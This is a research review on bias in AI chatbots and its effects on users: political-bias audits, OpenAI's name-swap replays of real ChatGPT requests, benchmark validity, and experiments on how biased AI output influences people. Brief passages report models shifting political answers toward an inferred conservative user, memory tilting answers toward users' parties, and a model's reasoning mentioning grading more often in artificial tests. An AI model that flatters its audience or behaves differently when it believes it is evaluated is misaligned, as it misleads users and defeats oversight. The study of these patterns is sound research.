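Politics is harder to test than gender because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage, personal opinions and language that amplified the user's own stance. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than OpenAI's earlier models. The remaining bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal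 questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 200 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political answers were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of opposing requests, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model scores well if it answers both requests with similar depth and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Favoritism toward Claude probably does not explain the ranking, because GPT-5 agreed with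 Sonnet's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time. However, both graders could miss the same biases.

Both companies chose their own definition of bias and used their own model as the main grader. Independent studies have used other standards and reached less favorable conclusions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

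These results do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's. A model could write equally good arguments for either party on request and still give left-leaning answers to open questions. Unequal approval also does not prove that the answers were unfair, since an accurate answer may please one side more than the other.

The country and the language matter too. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. Most of the models were usually near the middle of the Swedish parties, while Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender. Sweden's political middle may differ from that of the United States. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria to requests in different languages and found that models' neutrality changed with the language.

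A model's apparent leaning can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models three sets of political questions. All six leaned left by default but moved right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left moved the most, with a correlation of 0.80. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology, so their answers in a standard audit may be partly tailored to the inferred auditor. But the models furthest to the left also had the most room to move right, which could produce the same correlation.

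### When a different answer is fair

Adapting to a user can be good service. Someone who writes casually may prefer a casual reply, and a beginner may need a simpler explanation than an expert. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* defends settings that let users choose a tone, arguing that they change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. OpenAI's political test applies a similar standard. A model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral.

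Tone and substance are sometimes hard to separate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* criticizes models for failing to follow a user's dialect, while Van Koevering and Field criticize them for responding to a user's style. Both criticisms are reasonable, because a person who writes to a friend in African American English may not want a model to replace their voice, and a person who hedges when asking for a cover letter still wants a strong letter.

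Van Koevering and Field suggest that models should write for the document's audience. A cover letter, for example, should suit the employer even if the applicant asks for it tentatively. They object to telling users to write more directly, because that would put the burden on people whose ordinary style gets worse results.

It is less clear that the replies in their experiment were worse. They measured sophistication by average word length, and many employers would welcome an email with shorter words. Van Koevering told Dunham that an AI judge usually rated the replies to requests associated with men as more authoritative and competent, but human colleagues might disagree.

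Care workers use Gemma's summaries and need the same medical details about a woman as about a man, so there is no good reason to describe her illnesses more vaguely. A campaign that requests messages for women has asked the model to adapt, and readers may find a message about their actual concerns more useful. But the readers did not ask for gendered wording, and they do not see what the campaign sends to men.

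The harsher replies to men are a less obvious case, because the user is also the reader and some people may benefit from blunt criticism. But these users had given no sign of wanting it. Being blunt with them because they are men relies on a group average, much like assuming that a woman wants remote work.

Memory makes adaptation harder to notice. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment, run just before the US midterm elections, in which 160 ChatGPT users asked the same questions with the chatbot's memory of their earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, and the shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

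This result is preliminary and the shift is small. The shift could be helpful if the answers concentrated on issues that mattered to each user. But a voter who wanted to understand the other side would get a slightly less balanced account without asking for one.

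## What records of real chatbot use show, and who is able to see them

Researchers invented nearly all the requests in the experiments described so far. Everyday users mostly ask chatbots for other things, such as help with an email or a broken computer program, so tests on invented résumés can't show how often those users get biased answers. Measuring that requires requests from real users, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study done at OpenAI, used 1.1 million requests that people had sent to ChatGPT.

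First-person fairness means fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research concerned people whom a system judges, such as job or loan applicants. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

### Replaying requests under different names

ChatGPT often has access to a user's name. Its Memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations, most commonly the user's name. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. Users can also describe themselves in a profile called Custom Instructions.

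This let the researchers run paired experiments on real requests. They took the first message of a conversation and generated one answer with a stored name typical of one group, then another with a stored name typical of a different group. They used 30 names to study gender and 320 to study gender together with race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They tested six OpenAI models: o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, and four earlier ones (GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo).

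The requests were in English and came from paying subscribers in late 2023 and the first days of 2024. The researchers used only first messages because they couldn't replay a whole conversation under a new name. If the first answer had been different, the user might have written something else next.

A language model sorted the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story, debugging code or giving career advice. Only about 30% of requests fitted one of these tasks, so the results for individual tasks leave out most of what people asked. The overall results come from a random sample of all requests, so they also cover requests outside these tasks.

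One request in a public collection of chats read "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can stand for electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's stored name was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley. A real Ashley who received ideas for preschool activities would probably have blamed the ambiguous abbreviation.

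The difference also depended on the prompt's exact wording. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", ChatGPT suggested engineering 95% of the time for both names, so an auditor who tested only the second wording would have found no difference.

### Why the measure subtracts reverse stereotypes

Millions of answers are too many for people to read, so Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a rater. For each request, they gave it one answer written for a woman's name and one written for a man's. They asked whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

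The researchers did not show the rater which answer had gone to whom. In early trials they did, and it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often classified the same two answers that way again, which made no sense. Hiding the labels reduced this problem. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the ratings, in case the ratings favored whichever answer came first.

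A flagged pair can still be an accident. Suppose that ChatGPT suggests education projects half the time for everyone. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, purely by chance. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore calculated

net rate = (share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share of pairs that reverse it)

The table applies this formula to the "ece" request. It uses 50% as a round figure for Ashley and assumes that the rater flags every pair in which one person gets education and the other gets engineering.

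| Chance of education projects | Pairs that fit the stereotype | Pairs that reverse it | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% for Ashley, 5% for Anthony | 47.5% | 2.5% | 45% |
| 5% for both | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0 |

In the middle row, Ashley gets education and Anthony engineering in 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of pairs. The opposite happens in 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. With only two kinds of answer, the net rate always equals the difference between the two people's chances. If a is her chance of getting education projects and b is his, then

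a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

The subtraction removes chance differences. But like any test that changes only the user's name, the measure misses a skew that is the same for every user. Finding that skew requires counting answers to open requests.

### What the replays found

On a random sample of requests, the net rate at which a user's name led to harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of answer pairs for every model. This average includes many requests that give little opportunity for stereotyping. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks and highest on story writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task.

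Chance explains little of what the rater flagged. In GPT-4o mini's answers, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction. If names had made no difference, the two would have been equally common.

Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's answers for accuracy, clarity, completeness and six other qualities. They found no statistically significant gap by gender or race. This is reassuring, because giving one group worse help is the most serious kind of unfairness to users. But the result applies only to differences caused by a name. The researchers cite another study in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as having weaker English or less education.

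Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender ones. Travel was an exception, partly because models might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Gender stereotypes were most common in comparisons between White-sounding names and least common in comparisons between Asian-sounding names.

The researchers then compared four of the final models with earlier versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. They used 19 sets of requests, most chosen because they had shown bias. The net rate of gender stereotypes was about three times lower in the final version of GPT-4 Turbo and about 12 times lower in that of GPT-4o mini, and the reductions for the other two models fell in between.

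The request "What is 44:4" illustrates the change. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini interpreted it as a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and as a reference to chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. The final version answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Two answers are not proof, but they suggest how better answers can also be fairer, since a model that interprets the question correctly is less likely to draw on the user's name.

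The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may have made other changes after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement could also come from the narrowing of answers described earlier. For example, if a model suggested engineering to 90% of men and 80% of women, squaring the odds twice would raise both shares above 99% and shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to less than half a point.

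### How far to trust the rater

GPT-4o's ratings matter only if people would broadly agree with them. To check this, Eloundou and colleagues showed paid volunteers with varied backgrounds pairs of answers from public chats, using 50 pairs for the gender ratings.

| What the rater judged | Correlation with people's average rating | Pairs rated in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
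| Stereotypes, Asian and White names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes, Black and White names | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and White names | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender ratings are fairly reliable, and male and female volunteers gave similar judgments. The low rates of racial stereotypes are much less certain, especially for Hispanic names, because the automated rater may have missed stereotypes that people would have noticed.

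GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was rating answers by other OpenAI models, so it might have missed biases it shared with them. Eloundou and colleagues therefore tried raters from other companies and concluded that these did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B. For Hispanic names, though, Llama's correlation was 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's. The test was small, but it gives some reason to think another rater would have produced better evidence on that group.

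The study's design also limits its findings. The names were largely American, only two genders were recognized, and age and disability were not covered. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the request unchanged, so it can't show whether people get different answers because they write differently or ask about different things. Van Koevering and Field found that writing style can change the replies even when a name does not.

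### What OpenAI has published about newer models

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI later turned the method into a shorter test for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the current version. In this version, the user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the difference between the answers to men's and women's names.

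The test uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the score by 10 to estimate the rate in normal use. This is a practical way to track a known problem, but it is less suited to testing new models. Requests that exposed stereotypes in GPT-4o mini may not expose those of GPT-5.6, so a newer model could score well partly because its biases appear in answers to other requests. Dividing by 10 may also not be right for a different model.

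The card plots the scores on a chart, but the text doesn't state or discuss them. The card reports no equivalent test for race. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no section on fairness or bias, although OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but the detailed public evidence about bias in real ChatGPT requests concerns models that are at least two years old.

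### Searching for differences that nobody specified

The stereotype measure detects one kind of difference, but researchers can also use language models to search for differences they had not thought of. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind partly did this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had a language model write questions with a blank for a group of people, filled the blank with many groups, and compared how often a chatbot's replies were offensive for each group. This method can reveal a mistreated group that nobody had planned to check, but the researchers still have to decide in advance to look for offensiveness.

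Eloundou and colleagues left the kind of difference open as well. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads seven requests at a time, each with one answer written for each group. It lists any difference it sees more than once, in six words or fewer.
2. After many rounds, the model merges similar suggestions and turns each into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
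3. It answers every question for every pair of answers, without knowing which answer belongs to which group.
4. The researchers keep only the differences that remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The first step can produce false leads, because seven pairs often seem to share a pattern by chance. The last two steps test each lead on many thousands of pairs.

Across 100,000 requests to GPT-4o mini, the rater judged the answer to a user with a woman's name simpler in 52.1% of pairs, with ties split evenly. Answers to users with women's names were also slightly more concise, while answers to users with men's names more often included specific examples and more context. In stories, the model used female pronouns for the main character somewhat more often when the user had a woman's name, and its tone was slightly darker when the user had a man's name. Answers to users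 with Asian names were slightly more formal than answers to users with White names. The search found no significant differences between Black and White names.

These gaps are far too small for a user to notice. By the formula given earlier, someone might need more than 3,000 pairs of answers to establish that 52.1% was not an even split. People might not recognize the differences even when shown them. In one pair, both answers corrected the grammar of the same sentence. The rater was certain that the first was simpler, while people leaned slightly toward the second. Eloundou and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and expect that human ratings would be even closer to 50%.

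Some differences are harmless. A parent named Ashley may be pleased to get a story about a girl. The search produces a list of differences, and somebody then has to judge which of them treat people unfairly.

### Do standard bias tests predict bias in real use?

Most developers and researchers rely on ready-made tests, which are far cheaper than replaying a million requests. *Bias in Language Models* (2025), by Kristian Lum, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, examined whether such tests for gender and occupations predict what happens in ordinary use.

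Researchers took three measures of gender bias from standard tests with short answers: how often a model avoids gendered words, how far it favors one gender overall, and how closely it follows stereotypes about particular jobs. They then applied the same measures to longer texts that people might really request, which were bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Scores on the standard tests had no significant correlation with scores on the longer texts. Using a standard test to choose the least biased model for the more realistic tasks worked no better than chance.

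This is a serious problem for anyone who compares models by their benchmark scores. It fits the results of Le Jeune and colleagues, who found harmful associations in bedtime stories by models that did almost perfectly on a multiple-choice test. But the study covers one kind of bias, and the researchers chose the realistic tasks themselves. Although it shows that standard tests can fail to predict bias in longer writing, it doesn't show whether these stories predict bias across everything people ask.

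*HALF* (2025) tries to make tests more realistic by combining 12 datasets meant to reflect how organizations use language models. It gives bias in the most harmful settings three times as much weight as bias in the mildest ones, which include general-purpose chatbots. It justifies the low weight partly on the grounds that users usually have other sources of information and understand the system's limitations. That reasoning is weaker for the patterns discussed here, because a woman who gets a lower salary target from a chatbot could look elsewhere for advice but couldn't tell from the answer that she needs to.

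Other safety tests show that results from controlled tests can differ from those in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Models may also respond differently to conversations that look like tests. When OpenAI replayed real conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning very rarely mentioned how it would be graded, but such mentions were much more common in some artificial tests. Neither result concerns bias, but both are reasons to want evidence from real requests.

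### Who can see the records

OpenAI can check its tests against real use because it has the records. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer with one from the new model, and used software to look for content that breaks its rules. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method on an older model whose real record it already had, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

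A method that can estimate something so rare could probably also measure small differences between groups if OpenAI replayed each conversation under two names. But the card's forecasts cover disallowed content and misaligned behavior, and the fairness test uses a separate fixed set of requests.

Outsiders can't do any of this with ChatGPT's records, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that privacy prevents anyone else from fully reproducing their results. To help, they drew their published examples from two public collections of real chats, LMSYS and WildChat, and released the wording ChatGPT uses to pass a user's Custom Instructions to the model. An outside researcher can therefore send the same request twice, with "My name is Ashley" in one profile and "My name is Anthony" in the other, and compare the answers.

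Simulating chats with Custom Instructions is useful, but it probably understates the bias that ordinary users meet. The researchers could not give outsiders an exact way to imitate Memory, and in GPT-4o mini the rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions. The wording they released may help explain the difference, because it says the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and instructs the model to ignore it unless a request is directly related to it.

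Outsiders also have to guess what people ask. This makes it hard to estimate how often bias occurs overall, because the answer depends on how many users want salary advice, stories or help with code. It is less of a problem for a narrow question, such as whether a model gives men and women different salary advice. Outsiders can also recruit real users, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did when it tested Memory with 160 people, but volunteers are few and may differ from other users.

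*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that current research gives limited insight into how development decisions affect fairness in use. It recommends that model suppliers study these effects and disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to do so. It also recommends that companies building products on those models disclose information about their users and how they personalize answers, because these companies are closer to the users.

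There are good reasons not to publish the records. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers, and removing names does not always make such conversations anonymous. But researchers don't necessarily need to read them. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model do most of the reading and published only totals and general descriptions. A developer could run an outside researcher's test the same way and release the totals, including any unflattering ones. At present, the company whose product is being tested decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

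### How the law handles group patterns

Discrimination law has long dealt with harm that is visible only in totals. Under US employment law, a selection method can be illegal because of its disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group without being necessary for the job, even if nobody intended the result. Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If a screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which counts as evidence of disparate impact because it is below 0.80. Smaller gaps can also count if they are statistically and practically significant. GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap in the interview experiment by Gao and colleagues corresponds to a ratio of about 0.98, well above 0.80. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since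 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit every year and publish these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it sets no minimum ratio. The audits normally use records of real candidates, and outside researchers lack comparable records for chatbots. The four-fifths rule also doesn't apply when a chatbot suggests a salary or writes a story, because nobody is selecting or rejecting anyone.

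In the US, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the principle, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, so workers can still bring such cases themselves. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which covers apparently neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. It has no general numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires developers to examine the training data for bias. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

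## What experiments with people show about the effects

Counting a model's answers can show that it favors men or white candidates, but not whether anyone thinks or acts differently as a result. Users might ignore a slanted recommendation or rewrite a slanted draft. To test for an effect, researchers randomly assign people to see slanted output, balanced output or none, and compare what they do next.

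### Choosing whom to interview

Employers that screen applicants with AI usually have a person review the results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers would correct a biased system. They had 528 people in the US pick candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had chosen two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could see which group the participant favored.

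Participants did the first round without help. In the next three, they saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. They based the moderate level on how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and reversed the direction of the bias for some participants. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, as estimated by a statistical model.

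| Recommendations | AI favored white men | Participants favored white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward other men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward white men | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias toward other men | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the bias was severe, they resisted it only slightly. In exploratory analyses, people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still chose differently when they saw them, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

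These participants had little to lose by following the AI, because the four main candidates were equally good and no real job was at stake. A recruiter might be less willing to follow the AI if it passed over a clearly better applicant. But recruiters also face close decisions, and in the experiments on names and police calls, identity seemed to affect models most when the facts did not clearly favor one answer.

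The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. In the underlying paper, taking the test first raised the preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs by 13%, but neither this nor any other individual comparison was statistically significant. The test's effect did differ significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but that doesn't show that people followed the AI less. The experiment took about 25 minutes, so it can't show whether participants' preferences would have lasted after the recommendations stopped.

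Recommendations can also push people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women after reading descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Stereotypical descriptions strengthened the participants' own stereotyping, and descriptions that challenged stereotypes reversed it.

### Pictures and beliefs about jobs

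Seeing many pictures of male engineers might affect what people believe about engineers, even though a single picture makes no recommendation. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this with ordinary Google results in *Online images amplify gender bias*. In their experiment with 423 people in the US, one group searched for pictures of each of 22 occupations, another searched for descriptions of them in news articles, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants rated the gender they associated with each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

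People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. Some differences were much larger, such as for "model", where the average rating was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after seeing pictures. News text had no detectable effect compared with the control searches, probably in part because the descriptions mentioned gender much less often than the pictures showed it.

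Participants gave each rating after choosing a picture or description of the job, so the ratings may reflect what they had just seen more than a settled belief. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave them an implicit association test immediately afterward and again three days later. After three days, only the picture group still showed significantly more implicit bias than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive because the reliability of such tests is disputed. In a later experiment with 459 people, Guilbeault and colleagues found that image searches also strengthened biased beliefs about the ages of men and women in different jobs.

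For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Then 100 participants repeatedly picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups). At first they chose the white man 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They chose him significantly more often after viewing the AI pictures, three at a time, but not after viewing abstract patterns.

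None of those headshots would have been objectionable alone, so the experiment is unusually direct evidence that a skew across many acceptable pictures can influence people. But it covered only one job, and participants saw far more pictures of financial managers in a short time than they normally would.

### Learning a bias from a machine

Glickman and Sharot also followed a bias from people to an AI system and back. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

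The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a picture gives little clue to the label, always guessing the more common label is the most accurate strategy. Suppose 53% of labels are "sad" and the rest "happy", with no connection to the faces. Always guessing "sad" is then right 53% of the time, while randomly guessing "sad" 53% of the time and "happy" otherwise is right only about 50% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on such labels, it called every set of faces sad. When the labels were accurate but had the same small bias, it did not amplify the bias.

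New participants then judged 300 sets, seeing the classifier's answer after giving their own. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before this stage, and by its last part, 61% of their first answers were "sad". People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

Trust in AI explains part of the difference. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier but in 11% of disagreements with people. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements. Trusting a machine is often sensible, and in another task an accurate algorithm made participants more accurate. But they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

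In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI system, and they kept making the same kind of error as the system when they later worked alone.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Writing assistants could also affect opinions by suggesting words that users adopt as their own. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

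A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favored testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments in a list had less effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text.

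The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's position. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it immediately afterward reduced the shift. The researchers measured only the short-term effects of the writing.

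In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how AI suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session, showing them a replay, and analyzed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. The writer then judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of coming up with another. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers still felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything.

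The researchers in these studies made the assistants take sides, so the results show what a strong slant can do but not how much ordinary assistants change people's opinions.

### What ordinary assistants change

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that were not instructed to take a side. They asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

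About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. When AI helped, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more privileged. The odds of a higher rating were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income. AIraised perceived confidence most for the writers who seemed least confident without it, so differences between people became harder to see.

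Most writers did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about such changes did not reliably affect how often they edited the text or preferred it. In further tests, 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. AI writing was also more persuasive the more it distorted the writer's views and character.

This is better evidence about everyday tools than an experiment with a deliberately slanted assistant, but it mainly measures how writers appear to others. It doesn't show that the writers themselves became more extreme or that readers stayed persuaded.

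### How small biases add up

If users edit so little, a small bias could spread even when most of them would rather not have it. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) describes a mathematical model of this process by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin. In their model, users save time by accepting a generic answer, but it matches their preferences less well. They can get a closer match by giving the AI more information or editing its answer, but both take effort.

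A simplified version shows why sensible individual choices can have a large combined effect. Suppose an assistant shifts everyone's text by b points in the same direction. Each user values the lost accuracy at b², and correcting the text costs c in effort. A user will correct it only if

b² > c

If c is 25, a shift of 4 points is not worth correcting, because the user loses only 16 by leaving it. But if a million users all leave it, their combined writing moves by the full 4 points. Halving the shift to 2 points would cut each user's loss by three quarters, to 4, but the collective shift by only half. Individuals therefore have very little reason to correct small biases, even though shifts in the same direction do not cancel out.

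In the full model, people with common tastes accept the default, people with less common tastes put in more effort, and those with very unusual tastes don't use the tool. The AI-assisted content is therefore less varied than the population's preferences. If developers train the next model on that content, its default becomes even narrower, and users have to work harder to get anything different. Martin concludes that "any AI bias can actually turn into a societal bias".

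This conclusion comes from the model's assumptions, not from observations of society. Röttger and colleagues found a low rate of editing, which supports the assumption that users leave many small changes alone, but the effort of editing may not be the main reason. More than half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had written themselves. If users like the altered version, making editing easier may not change much.

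### When AI output becomes training data

A bias could also grow if future models learn from pictures and text that biased models produced. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing real training pictures with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same captions. They trained new models with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the pictures replaced.

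In tests of how well an open version of CLIP matched pictures with text, the gap between age groups widened as the share of AI pictures rose, but the gap between men and women narrowed. The gap by skin tone stayed the same in one test. About half of the comparisons for this model showed no clear trend. Of two models that wrote captions, one became more biased by skin tone, and neither showed a consistent change in gender bias.

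Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias did not always grow. The real pictures were already skewed, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in one set used for testing. Many AI pictures also had blurred faces, which may have made it harder for models to learn about gender or age. If blurring explains some of the improvement, that improvement could disappear as image generators get better.

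The experiment is good evidence that AI pictures do not automatically make the next model more biased, but it tested only one round of training, and none of the new models generated pictures. The largest training set had fewer than three million images, compared with about 400 million for the original CLIP.

Over many rounds, how developers choose the data may matter more. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyzed this mathematically, using the variance of a bell curve to represent the variety in the data. Earlier work had shown that if each model learns only from the previous model's output, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If developers keep all the earlier data, including the original real data, the expected share of the variance that survives approaches

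sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where n is the number of examples added in each round. With 200 examples, about 99% survives.

Filtering can undo this protection. If a hospital keeps only the artificial patient records that most resemble its own patients, every round removes some of the unusual records, and the next model learns what is normal from the rest. Qiao and colleagues proved that under such selection the variance falls to zero even when the hospital keeps all the old data. After t rounds, the variance is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), where ψ is a positive number that depends on the selection.

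A simpler invented example shows how quickly a minority could shrink if each model learned only from the filtered output of the last. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the records, and the filter keeps 80% of that group's records but 95% of everyone else's. The group's share falls to about 8.6% after one round and 2% after ten.

The rare cases in the mathematical analysis are statistical patterns, not social groups. A minority would disappear in this way only if its records differed from the majority's in ways the filter detected. Qiao and colleagues focus on organizations with little data, such as individual hospitals and banks. A developer with a broader collection of data for comparison could avoid much of the problem. Simulations suggest that organizations could also reduce it by combining information about their data without sharing the records.

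### From a short experiment to a whole society

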